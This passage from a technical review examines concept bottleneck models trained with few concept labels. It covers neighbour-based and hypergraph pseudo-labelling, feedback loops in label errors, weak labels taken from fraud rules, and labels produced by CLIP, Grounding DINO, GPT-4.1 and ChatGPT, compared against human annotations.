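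Correcting concepts improves SSCBM's predictions. In one example, the model misclassified a great crested flycatcher as a Swainson's warbler until someone corrected its prediction for "brown wing". When trained with 10% of the labels, SSCBM was less accurate than the fully labelled models before any corrections, but reached about the same species accuracy once every group of concepts had been corrected. On CUB, though, a complete set of correct concepts identifies the species, so accuracy after the first few corrections is a better guide to practical use than accuracy after all of them.

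### Removing one pseudo-label at a time

To measure how much each pseudo-label contributes, Hu and colleagues removed one and aligned the other with the model's own concept predictions. The next table gives the CUB results as percentages for the same five labelling levels.

| Version of SSCBM | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both pseudo-labels | 89.0 / 90.0 / 90.9 / 91.5 / 92.1 | 66.7 / 67.4 / 67.7 / 68.4 / 70.1 |
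| Without the neighbour label | 87.8 / 90.0 / 91.0 / 90.6 / 91.9 | 59.9 / 66.0 / 67.3 / 68.0 / 69.0 |
| Without the heatmap label | 80.9 / 80.6 / 80.6 / 80.7 / 80.7 | 65.2 / 65.7 / 64.7 / 65.4 / 64.5 |

Without the heatmap label, CUB concept accuracy stayed at about 80.6% even with more labelled photographs, close to the 80% from always answering "absent". The model still identified about 65% of the birds, so its concept vectors must have carried a good deal of species information that was missing from its concept predictions.

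The other datasets had even lower concept scores without the heatmap label. Derm7pt has 19 yes-or-no columns for its seven criteria. If each lesion has one value per criterion, always answering "absent" would be correct in 12 of the 19 columns, or 63%, while the ablated model scored 55 to 57%. By the same reasoning, always answering "absent" would score 65% on WBCatt, where the ablated model scored 58 to 61%.

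These results probably make neighbour labels look worse than they are. On all three datasets, the ordinary CEM trained on neighbour labels had higher concept accuracy than SSCBM without the heatmap label, although both used the same kind of pseudo-label. Some of the ablated model's failure may therefore come from how it was trained. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the pseudo-labels were correct, which would settle the question.

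Removing the neighbour label had much less effect. On CUB, concept accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points and rose slightly at one labelling ratio, although Hu and colleagues write that the removal significantly degrades both concept and task accuracy. Task accuracy fell by almost seven points with one labelled photograph per species, and by 0.4 to 1.5 points with more. The neighbour label helped more on Derm7pt, adding 0.6 to 4.3 points of concept accuracy and 2.5 to 6.0 points of diagnostic accuracy. On WBCatt, it added three points of concept accuracy with one labelled image per class, but only 0.2 points with 20% of images labelled.

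So the step that spreads labels from one photograph to another contributes least on the dataset with the most classes and concepts. Most of SSCBM's advantage in concept accuracy there comes from making the model's predictions consistent with its own heatmaps. The experiment also lacks a simpler comparison, a CEM trained on the species labels of all the photographs with a masked loss that skips missing concept labels. The CEM that Huang and colleagues trained on CUB with 10% of the labels reached 90.1% concept accuracy, against 90.9% for SSCBM. The two models' training differed in other ways, but the small gap makes the missing comparison important.

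### Hypergraphs for medical images

Neighbour labels are only as good as the similarity measure. An encoder trained on everyday photographs may group ultrasound scans by brightness or scanner make rather than by clinical findings. To address this, *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the embeddings to the medical images during training. Its model, HyperCBM, also uses relationships between concepts.

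In a hypergraph, each edge, called a hyperedge, can connect any number of points instead of just two. HyperCBM uses one hypergraph for the concepts in an image and another for the positions in its feature map.

In the concept hypergraph, each point is the vector of one concept. The model measures the cosine similarity between every pair of concept vectors and sets a threshold equal to the average similarity between a concept and its closest neighbours. Each concept forms a group, called a hyperedge, with the concepts whose similarity to it exceeds the threshold, up to a maximum number. For example, an irregular outline and a blurred margin might belong to the same group. An attention mechanism learns how strongly the members of a group relate to each other and gives each group a weight.

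The model then passes information between the concepts in each group. If the rows of C are the concept vectors, one round of updating gives

C′ = σ(D_v⁻¹ H W D_e⁻¹ Hᵀ C Θ) + C

The matrix H records which concepts belong to which groups. From right to left in the formula, Θ is a learned transformation, HᵀC adds up the vectors in each group, and D_e⁻¹ turns the sums into averages. W weights the groups, H adds up the results from each concept's groups, and D_v⁻¹ divides that sum by the number of groups the concept belongs to. The model then applies a non-linear function σ and adds the original vectors back so that the concept vectors don't all become alike.

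This can help the model infer a faint finding from others that usually accompany it. It can also make the concepts less independent, since each concept's vector now contains information about the other concepts in its group. This matters most for patients with unusual combinations of findings, and the harm would barely affect average accuracy.

Each hyperedge in the image hypergraph connects positions with similar features within one image's feature map. The model updates the features at each position with information from its hyperedges, then measures the distances between the unlabelled image and its nearest labelled neighbours. As in SSCBM, the pseudo-label is an average of the neighbours' labels weighted by reciprocal distance, so the hypergraph changes only the features used to compute the distances.

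Yang and colleagues tested HyperCBM on three medical datasets:

- PAS contains 671 ultrasound scans for grading placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous condition in which the placenta attaches too deeply to the womb. A medical vision-language model proposed its 45 concepts, and two senior radiologists confirmed them.
- BrEaST contains 254 breast ultrasound images after the researchers removed the normal ones. It has seven concepts, and the task is to distinguish benign from malignant lesions.
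- The SkinCon experiment uses 3,205 skin images and 22 concepts.

The table gives averages over five training runs, first with 10% and then with 40% of the concept labels. The accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS, CBM | 77.5 / 79.3 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 65.9 / 73.6 |
| PAS, SSCBM | 73.8 / 78.2 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 73.8 / 76.4 |
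| PAS, HyperCBM | 81.6 / 84.1 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 76.9 / 78.7 |
| BrEaST, CBM | 68.2 / 70.9 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 62.0 / 61.6 |
| BrEaST, SSCBM | 71.4 / 73.9 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 61.6 / 72.9 |
| BrEaST, HyperCBM | 72.5 / 76.3 | 0.57 / 0.62 | 65.5 / 75.3 |
| SkinCon, CBM | 88.2 / 89.8 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 72.4 / 72.4 |
| SkinCon, SSCBM | 88.0 / 88.8 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 73.9 / 74.9 |
| SkinCon, HyperCBM | 88.3 / 89.9 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 74.0 / 75.9 |

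HyperCBM did best in this comparison, most clearly on PAS. With 10% of the PAS labels, or about 47 scans, its concept AUC was 0.64, close to the 0.65 of a plain CBM trained with every label. With 40% of the labels, it matched the diagnostic accuracy of an ordinary image network, which was 78.2%.

The concept AUCs are still low. On SkinCon with a tenth of the labels, HyperCBM had a concept AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, even though its concept accuracy was 88%. With every label, the AUC reached only 0.62, so missing labels are not the only difficulty. A clinician could not rely on individual concept predictions at this level, even if the diagnosis were accurate.

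Several of the differences in diagnostic accuracy are also small compared with the variation between runs. On PAS with 10% of the labels, HyperCBM led SSCBM by 3.1 points, while the standard deviations were 3.9 and 3.0 points. Each test set holds a fifth of the images, so BrEaST's has only about 51, and one image changes the accuracy by about two points. HyperCBM's diagnostic accuracy on BrEaST was 75.3% with 40% of the labels but 64.7% with 80%, which is hard to explain except as chance.

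An ablation with 10% of the labels suggests that the gains from the two hypergraphs largely overlap. On PAS, concept accuracy was 73.6% with neither, 80.4% with only the concept hypergraph, 80.6% with only the image-based pseudo-labelling, and 81.6% with both. On BrEaST, using both raised concept accuracy from 69.2% to 72.5% but left diagnostic accuracy unchanged at 65.5%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis depends on the concepts. They set every concept score above a cut-off to zero. As they lowered the cut-off to 0.1, diagnostic accuracy on PAS fell from 72.9% to 56.4%. This shows that the diagnosis depends on the concept scores, but it doesn't show that correcting the scores would improve the diagnosis.

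### How neighbour errors grow

A wrong label on one photograph can affect many unlabelled ones. If 10% of the photographs have labels and each of the others has two labelled neighbours, each labelled photograph serves as a neighbour 18 times on average, or 38 times if only 5% have labels. Rechecking the labels is therefore more useful here than in ordinary training, where each wrong label affects one example.

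If training also changes the embeddings, a wrong pseudo-label can reinforce itself. Suppose an unlabelled bird has a brown belly. Its nearest labelled neighbour, at distance 0.2, has a red belly, and the next, at 0.3, has a brown one. The pseudo-label for "red belly" is 0.6. Training on it tends to move the photograph's embedding towards those of red-bellied birds. If the distances become 0.15 and 0.35, the pseudo-label rises to 0.70, and at 0.10 and 0.40 it is 0.80. The model looks increasingly certain, although nobody has provided new evidence about the belly.

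HyperCBM can suffer from this kind of feedback. It keeps the encoder that finds neighbours fixed during each pass through the training data, then replaces it with the latest version from the model. Fixing the encoder prevents the pseudo-labels from shifting during a pass, and the updates between passes let the embeddings adapt to medical images. But errors learned in one pass can affect the choice of neighbours in the next. Keeping the encoder fixed throughout training would avoid the feedback but prevent the embeddings from adapting.

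Label spreading can also pass errors directly from one unlabelled example to another. SSCBM and HyperCBM take labels only from examples that people labelled, so an error on one unlabelled example can affect others only by changing the model.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026), a paper on training language models, lists the usual remedies for this accumulation of errors, including keeping only confident pseudo-labels, requiring consistent predictions, and averaging a teacher model with its student. Confidence is an unreliable filter for rare concepts. Suppose each of a crested bird's two nearest neighbours has an independent 40% chance of being crested. Both will be crested 16% of the time, and neither will be 36% of the time. If the algorithm keeps only unanimous pseudo-labels, more than two thirds of the labels it keeps for crested birds will be wrong.

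These errors matter even if the task score does not fall. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that moderate noise in concept labels can impair predictions, interpretability and the effect of corrections at the same time.

### Checking pseudo-labels against expert labels

Detecting the feedback requires expert labels that the algorithm never uses. Before spreading any labels, one can set aside perhaps 100 labelled examples and exclude them from both the concept loss and the pool of neighbours. The algorithm then gives them pseudo-labels as if they were unlabelled, and one can count how many match the expert labels. All of a patient's images should be either in this set or outside it, because a near-identical scan outside the set would make the pseudo-labels seem more accurate than they are.

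The check is most useful when repeated after each pass through the training data. If the model agrees more and more with its pseudo-labels while the pseudo-labels agree less with the experts, the model is learning its own mistakes. Training loss can fall whether this is happening or the model is really improving, so it is not enough to tell the two apart. As with the model's own predictions, accuracy and recall are best checked separately for each concept.

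Comparing the same examples before and after makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that between two passes, one concept's pseudo-label goes from right to wrong in 12 of the 100 examples and from wrong to right in 3. If both directions were equally likely, 12 or more of the 15 changes would be for the worse only about 1.8% of the time. But among 112 concepts with the same number of changes, about two would look this bad by chance, so one such result needs a second check.

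Before training starts, a leave-one-out test can measure whether the initial embeddings group examples by the concepts of interest, without extra labels. The test hides the labels of each labelled example in turn and predicts them from the other labelled examples. It doesn't work well with one labelled example per class, because hiding that example leaves its class with none. It also gives overly optimistic results once the encoder has trained on the same labels.

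If the pseudo-labels for a concept are poor from the start, it is safer to leave the missing labels out of the loss or collect more human labels. If the pseudo-labels start well and get worse, going back to the earlier ones and keeping the encoder that finds neighbours fixed can help. The natural baseline is a model trained on the human labels alone with a masked loss, since spreading labels is worthwhile only if it beats that model on the held-out examples. If the held-out examples have guided any of these choices, the final evaluation needs a separate set.

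## Taking concept labels from rules, text and pretrained models

Spreading labels from neighbour to neighbour still requires people to label some examples first. Existing rules or a pretrained model can also label examples that nobody has looked at. These weak labels are easy to collect by the million, but their errors are often systematic. If a fraud rule mislabels gift card purchases, it mislabels all of them, so collecting more labels from the same rule doesn't average out the error.

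### Rules that already exist

*Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021) took concept labels from the rules of a system that detects fraud in online shopping. Their CBM predicts 14 concepts for each transaction, such as "suspicious payment", and uses them to predict whether the transaction is fraudulent.

Companies that process payments usually know which past transactions were fraudulent and which rules each one triggered, but they rarely record an analyst's reasons. Belém and colleagues approximated those reasons by using each rule's readable description to map it to one or more concepts. For example, a rule about risky product styles maps to "suspicious items", and a rule about a user trying several cards in a week maps to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Fraud experts checked the mapping, and a program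 then gave each transaction the concepts of all the rules it had triggered. The human work depends on the number of rules, so labelling more transactions requires no extra human work. However, a concept is labelled "absent" whenever no matching rule fires, so the label can be wrong if the rules don't cover every form the concept takes.

This produced weak labels for about 4.8 million training transactions, or 67 million concept labels. Human annotators had also labelled about 1,300 transactions, of which 842 were available for training. The researchers compared three ways to use these labels:

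- **Expert labels only.** The model trains on the 842 transactions.
- **Two stages.** The model first trains on the weak labels and then on the expert ones. In the second stage, the early layers stay fixed and only the concept and decision layers change, so that a few hundred examples can't erase what the model learned from millions.
- **Mixed batches.** The model trains from the start on small batches in which 10% of the transactions have expert labels and the rest have weak ones.

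The researchers measured concepts by mean average precision and fraud detection by recall when the model wrongly flags 5% of legitimate transactions. With expert labels only, the best fraud recall was about 15%, and only six models scored above 50% on the concepts. With weak labels only, most models caught over half of the fraud, but their concept scores fell to 20–30%. Models therefore learned the concepts better from 842 expert-labelled transactions than from 4.8 million weakly labelled ones. When the researchers compared the two kinds of label directly, they also found little overlap.

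The second stage repaired much of this damage. Fine-tuning on expert labels alone gave the best compromise. Compared with the expert-only baseline, it improved the concept score by 9% and fraud recall by 418%, to nearly 80%. When weak labels were mixed into the second stage, concept scores rose with the share of expert labels in each batch. Training on mixed batches from the start gave better concepts than weak labels alone, but was worse than the two-stage schedule on both measures. One possible reason is repetition, since with expert labels making up 10% of every batch, each of the 842 expert-labelled transactions would appear more than 600 times in a single pass through the weak labels.

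The large gain in fraud recall is little evidence that the weak concept labels help, because the baseline was trained on the fraud verdicts of only 842 transactions, although correct verdicts were available for millions. A fairer baseline would use a masked loss to train on the fraud verdicts of all the transactions and the concept labels of the 842. The evidence for better concept predictions is the 9% gain, which comes from one private dataset and two random seeds.

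### Image-text similarity and detection

Few image collections come with a set of rules, but a VLM can compare any photograph with a written concept. CLIP, the most common choice, has one encoder for images and another for text, and represents both as vectors in the same space. A concept's score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector for the concept's description, such as "red belly". This score is not a probability, and it has no natural cut-off above which the concept counts as present. It may also reflect the whole scene, so a red bird with a white belly could score well for "red belly".

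LaBo feeds these similarities directly into a linear layer that predicts the class. It needs no concept labels because it has no concept predictor to train, but CLIP has to process every new image. Label-free CBM instead trains a concept layer to reproduce the similarities, then trains a sparse linear classifier on the layer's output. This transfers CLIP's knowledge to another network, which may also reproduce CLIP's mistakes.

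VLG-CBM, as described by Debole and colleagues, uses a detector called Grounding DINO. Given an image and a phrase, the detector draws a box around each region that seems to match the phrase and gives each box a confidence score. VLG-CBM discards low-confidence detections, turns the rest into yes-or-no labels, and trains the concept layer on them with cross-entropy. It can also add the contents of the boxes to the training images, so that the model learns to recognise a beak without its usual background. A person can use the boxes to check which part of the image each label came from, which a similarity score alone doesn't show.

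All three methods can work with a list of concepts written by experts, but their developers usually had a language model write the list. Debole and colleagues found that the lists for bird photographs included "a loud, harsh cry", which a photograph can't show, as well as "a trackpad or mouse" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". A VLM still returns a score for such phrases, and the classifier can use that score.

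A more serious flaw in VLG-CBM's original labelling procedure is that concept labels can reveal the class. The procedure assigns each concept to certain classes, then looks for it only in images of those classes. This saves computation, but if "striped tail" is assigned to only one species, a positive label identifies that species. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports a test that replaced every concept with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza". The model still identified birds about as accurately as an ordinary network, using only one or two concepts per prediction. When the detector instead looked for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random phrases. Labelling ImageNet this way, with its 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, would take about 300 GPU-days.

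### Asking a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model can label concepts directly by answering questions such as whether an image shows a red belly. Asking about every concept in every image would be expensive, so *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* labels at most about 1,000 images per concept. It takes its candidate concepts from an image network that already performs the task. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the first network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are the candidate concepts, and GPT-4.1 names each one after seeing images that activate it and images that don't.

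The pipeline also uses the feature's activations to choose which images to label. It selects up to 500 images from the top 5% of images that activate the feature. If that top 5% contains fewer than 500 images, it takes the 500 with the strongest activations instead, or every active image if there are fewer than 500. It then adds an equal number of images that don't activate the feature. Half of these are random, and the other half are those most similar to the active images, which are harder to distinguish from them. The pipeline spreads both groups across the classes so that the concept doesn't become a proxy for one class.

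GPT-4.1 receives the chosen images in grids of 25, along with the concept's name and a reference grid of the 25 images that activate the feature most strongly. It labels the concept as present (1) or absent (0) in each chosen image. All other images get −1 for that concept, meaning "not annotated", and the masked loss skips these entries. The 0 and 1 labels fill about 8% of the table on CUB and less than 0.1% on ImageNet.

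Sampling this way avoids the shortage of positives that makes random labelling inefficient for rare concepts. But roughly half of the selected images are likely positives, whatever the concept's real base rate, so the model's probabilities will tend to be too high for ordinary images. The positives are also mostly clear cases, which leaves few labels for the borderline images that a user would most want help with. Someone starting from an expert's list of concepts would have no matching features and would need another way to pick candidates, such as CLIP similarity.

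Labelling one concept costs $0.14 and takes about two minutes. That is about 0.014 cents per label, compared with the 0.2 to 0.5 cents that Patterson and Hays estimated for crowdworkers. Labelling the 2,648 concepts for ImageNet cost about $370.

To validate the labels, the researchers compared GPT-4.1's answers with those of CUB's crowdworkers. They used 25 photographs for each of the 293 attributes with at least 50 positive examples, or 7,325 labels in total.

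| How GPT-4.1 labelled the photographs | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Grid of 25, concept name only | 65.9% |
| Grid of 25, with reference images | 69.5% |
| One photograph at a time, with reference images | 74.0% |

Showing one photograph at a time was the most accurate method, but it requires 25 times as many requests, which would raise the cost for ImageNet to about $9,250. The crowdworkers also made mistakes, so the researchers consider the differences between methods more informative than the absolute figures.

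Even so, 70% agreement is low for training labels. In a related test, GPT-4.1 marked the concept as present in about 20% of the photographs that ordinarily lacked it. If that rate also applied here and half of the photographs showed the concept, GPT-4.1 would have found only about 59% of the positives, and a smaller share if fewer than half showed it.

The researchers also tested whether bad reference images mislead GPT-4.1. They replaced 5 of the 25 reference images with images of a different concept, then measured how often the model wrongly marked photographs showing that other concept. It wrongly marked 23.2% of them, against 19.8% of ordinary negatives. The researchers consider the difference negligible, but each of the 293 grids had only one photograph of the other concept, so the data are also compatible with an increase of about eight points.

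The trained model predicted its concepts on CUB's test photographs with an AUC of 0.90. The test labels also came from GPT-4.1, so this AUC measures how well the model imitates its labeller, including any consistent mistakes. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, for both naming and labelling lowered the AUC to 0.74. Species accuracy, averaged over several limits on the number of concepts per prediction, hardly changed, at 74.0% against 74.2%. The choice of labeller can therefore change concept AUC substantially with little effect on task accuracy. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, switching to InternVL3.5 also lowered task accuracy, from 73.6% to 68.8%.

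### Labelling text at scale

Language models can label text directly, but even cheap requests would cost too much for the trillions of words used to train a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, had a large model label a sample and trained a much smaller one to label the rest. Guide Labs, where they work, used the labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts before its output. Unlike a plain CBM, it also has unnamed concepts and a remainder that can carry information to the output.

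Madsen and colleagues drew their concepts from text instead of starting with a list. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used the language model Mistral-Small to tag each one with its topic, purpose, tone and other properties. This gave about 14 million distinct tags, many of them near-duplicates such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". A clustering algorithm grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters. The researchers removed about 17,000 clusters whose tags did not belong together, used the language model to name the rest, and merged similar names, which left just over 33,000 concepts.

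Each passage is labelled only with the concepts of its own tags, so every label is positive. If a passage about a lost dog has no "veterinary medicine" tag, the concept may still apply, so the passage remains unlabelled for it. Positive labels alone can't train an ordinary classifier, because a model that always predicts "present" would make no mistakes on them.

The smaller annotator therefore combines a cross-entropy loss on the positives with a positive-unlabelled loss. In its usual form, this second loss is

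π · R⁺(P) + max(0, R⁻(U) − π · R⁻(P))

where π is the concept's base rate. R⁺(P) is the average loss on the known positives when their label is "present", and R⁻(P) is their average loss if one labels them "absent". R⁻(U) is the average loss on the unlabelled passages if one labels all of them "absent". Some of those passages do contain the concept, so the formula subtracts their expected contribution. What remains estimates the loss on the true negatives, and the maximum stops it from becoming negative. The correction is only as good as the estimate of π, which is hard to obtain when nobody has labelled negatives.

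The researchers trained the annotator, which has a text encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, on about 2.3 million passages chosen to include enough examples of rare concepts. They then ran it on about 11 billion passages, nearly 5,000 times as many.

Another language model rated how relevant the labels were to their passages from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a success. The concepts inherited from the original tags averaged 3.50, while the annotator's predictions on new passages averaged 2.94. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on a small matched sample. These ratings cover only the labels a passage received, so a relevant concept that the annotator missed doesn't lower the score. The ratings are therefore closer to a measure of precision than of recall.

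Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people understood the concepts. For each concept, they listed the words that appear unusually often in its passages. Nine people wrote names for 100 concepts based on these lists. They judged that the words clearly formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, and that they did not in 17%. For 34 of these concepts, eight people then rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human ones 3.50. This suggests that the machine-written names are good, but doesn't show that the annotator applies them to the right passages.

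The distinction between "absent" and "unlabelled" seems to disappear when Steerling-8B itself is trained. Its concept loss, as written, gives every concept a target of 1 or 0, so a concept that the annotator failed to assign counts as absent. The labels also apply to whole passages, while the model predicts concepts for each token, a word or piece of a word. It combines the token probabilities pₜ into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

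p_passage = 1 − Πₜ(1 − pₜ)

If a passage has 100 tokens and the concept has a 3% probability at each one, the passage gets a probability of 95%. A single wrong "absent" label therefore lowers the concept's probability for many tokens.

### How VLM labels compare with human labels

Most work on VLM-based CBMs reports task accuracy, which shows little about the concepts. In April 2025, Debole and colleagues compared such models with a CBM trained on each dataset's own labels. They call these labels expert annotations, although CUB's came from crowdworkers. They tested LaBo, Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and a simple model trained on answers to questions about images, generated by the small VLM LLaVA-Phi3. For each dataset, every model used the same human-written list of concepts, with 42 for Shapes3d, 39 for CelebA and 112 for CUB.

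They began with the labels themselves. The next table gives the average precision and recall of each labeller, measured against the datasets' labels.

| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The researchers had to fit a classifier for each concept to turn CLIP's output into yes-or-no labels, so its figures don't describe raw similarities.

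The labellers did worst on Shapes3d, even though its images show only coloured objects in a room. Debole and colleagues suggest that computer-drawn scenes are too unlike the photographs that VLMs learn from. The wording of the concepts may also be to blame. The list has eight sizes, from "miniscule" to "enormous", and even a person would need to see examples to tell a "slightly big object" from a "big object".

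The high agreement on CUB may be partly due to the species labels. The instructions to LLaVA began by naming the image's class, and a model given the species can answer from general knowledge about it. On CelebA, the class is the person's gender, so the prompt gave LLaVA the gender before asking about moustaches and lipstick. This may help explain why the CBM trained on those answers leaked so heavily, and why "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were among the concepts it mixed up most with others. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but leaving the class out of the question is an easy precaution. If LLaVA twice failed to give a clear answer, the researchers recorded the concept as "absent", but leaving the label blank would have been safer.

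The trained models gave the following results. Higher is better in every column except leakage.

| Dataset and model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3d, LLaVA answers | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Shapes3d, LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d, Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
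| Shapes3d, VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA, CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA, LLaVA answers | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| CelebA, LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| CelebA, Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB, CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB, LLaVA answers | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
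| CUB, LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| CUB, Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CUB, VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Human labels gave the best concept AUC and DCI on all three datasets. The task score was a poor guide to concept quality. On Shapes3d, Label-free CBM recognised the target object almost as well as the CBM with human labels, but its concepts were poor and leaked heavily. On CelebA, all three established VLM methods predicted gender better than the CBM with human labels, but their concepts were much worse.

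The concept AUCs need some caution because most of the VLM models score well below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Reversing a model's scores would turn an AUC of 0.17 into 0.83. Random labelling errors wouldn't cause this, and Debole and colleagues don't explain it. The DCI scores show the same gap and are better evidence for it, because the random forest behind them can use a reversed score as easily as a correct one.

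Debole and colleagues concluded that VLMs were not yet an accurate substitute for high-quality expert annotations. They tested fairly small models of the time and left larger ones for later work because of the compute required. However, GPT-4.1's modest agreement with CUB's crowdworkers suggests that a larger model alone doesn't solve the problem.

### When machine labels are good enough

VLM labels came closest to human labels in VLG-CBM's results on CUB. The model reached a concept AUC of 0.79 and a DCI of 0.60, compared with 0.91 and 0.75 with human labels. It had less leakage, but its species F1 was nine points lower. Detection suits concepts that name a visible part of the object, such as "black wing", although restricting the search by species could also have contributed to the result.

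If only task accuracy matters, machine labels often work as well as human ones. On CUB, Label-free CBM came within a point of the CBM trained with human labels, using the same 112 concepts. LaBo did much worse, but it was the only model whose image network had not already been trained on CUB. In their original experiments, these methods used far more concepts, from 370 for Label-free CBM to at least 2,000 for LaBo, and reported higher accuracy. Debole and colleagues suspect that long lists help because they let more information through, even when some concepts are meaningless.

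Machine labels are useful mainly because they make CBMs possible where nobody would pay for human labels. At 0.2 cents per label, having crowdworkers judge the 2,648 ImageNet concepts on 1,000 images each would cost over $5,000, and someone would still have to list the concepts first. With labels from GPT-4.1, the CBM reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary network it came from. No human labels exist for those concepts, so the relevant alternative is a model without named concepts.

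Pretrained models help least in specialised fields. *AnyBottle* notes that concept extractors trained on web data rarely cover the fine distinctions of a particular domain, and expert labels for these concepts are often the most expensive. Debole and colleagues recommend using a VLM's confidence during training and collecting human labels for the concepts it handles badly. Both require knowing which concepts the VLM handles badly, and if it is confidently wrong about "atypical pigment network", nobody can detect the error without some labels from a dermatologist.

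## Correcting machine-made labels with a few expert ones

Expert labels can reveal a pretrained model's errors and help correct them. Belém and colleagues took the simplest approach, training on weak labels first and expert labels afterwards. Other methods use both kinds at once. One of the most recent methods uses a pretrained model's embeddings but not its labels.

### Blending human and ChatGPT labels

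In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023) combined human concept labels with labels from ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. They used MixUp, which trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples. Their examples are restaurant and film reviews, with a label of "positive", "negative" or "unknown" for each concept, such as the food or the acting. People had labelled 1,755 restaurant reviews for training but only 100 film reviews. ChatGPT labelled another 2,000 restaurant reviews and 1,000 film reviews, with three human-labelled examples in each prompt.

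Across eight concepts, ChatGPT's agreement with the human labels ranged from 60.5% for a film's emotional effect to 78.7% for a restaurant's service. Even the higher figures are not impressive. ChatGPT scored 77.7% on restaurant noise, where always answering "unknown" would have scored 78.7%.

To blend two reviews i and j, the method averages everything about them:

z = λzᵢ + (1 − λ)zⱼ,  c = λcᵢ + (1 − λ)cⱼ,  y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

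Here zᵢ is the vector that a language model produces for review i, cᵢ its concept labels and yᵢ its task label. The weight λ is random but at least 0.5, so each blend stays closer to one of the reviews. If λ is 0.8 and the two food labels are "positive" and "negative", the target is 80% positive and 20% negative. Mixing a wrong label from ChatGPT with another label therefore makes the model less likely to learn the mistake with full confidence.

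The table gives concept accuracy, in percent, for CBMs built on two language models.

| Reviews and language model | Human labels only | ChatGPT labels added | ChatGPT labels added, with MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, BERT | 93.7 | 89.6 | 94.4 |
| Restaurants, RoBERTa | 96.1 | 91.5 | 96.3 |
| Films, BERT | 80.2 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Films, RoBERTa | 86.7 | 94.0 | 96.4 |

Adding ChatGPT's labels without MixUp helped when people had labelled only 100 reviews but hurt when they had labelled 1,755. With MixUp, the added labels no longer hurt. However, the enlarged datasets include extra concepts that ChatGPT proposed, and their test splits include reviews that only ChatGPT labelled. The scores in the last two columns may therefore partly measure agreement with ChatGPT, and they are not directly comparable with those in the first column.

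The gain of 2 to 5 points from MixUp is more reliable because both models used the same data. But Tan and colleagues did not try MixUp on the human labels alone, so some of the gain may be unrelated to ChatGPT's mistakes. The method also doesn't treat ChatGPT's labels as less reliable than human ones. In the setting that worked best, the loss gave equal weight to blends made mostly from ChatGPT's labels and blends made mostly from human labels.

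### Adjusting CLIP's scores

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses expert labels to adjust a VLM's scores. It finds that CLIP tends to apply a bird's main colour to all its parts. For one orange and black bird, CLIP's highest-scoring concepts included an orange tail, throat, breast and forehead.

Their model keeps CLIP's image-text similarity as a starting point and adds a learned correction:

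C = similarity(x) + P(x) · W

C contains photograph x's scores for all the concepts. P(x) is a list of 768 numbers that CLIP's image encoder computes by averaging over the parts of the photograph. W is a table of weights that training adjusts. On CUB, where the researchers used all 312 attributes, W has about 240,000 entries, which is far too many to learn reliably from a few labels without further guidance.

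A contrastive loss provides that guidance by using the task labels. Each training batch contains pairs of photographs from the same class. For a pair i and j, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)/τ) / Σₘ≠ᵢ exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cₘ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant and the sum covers every other photograph in the batch. The loss falls when two photographs of the same class have similar concept scores and photographs of different classes have different ones. Labels on a few photographs can then influence the scores for the rest of the class. The full objective adds a task loss for all the photographs and a concept loss for the labelled ones.

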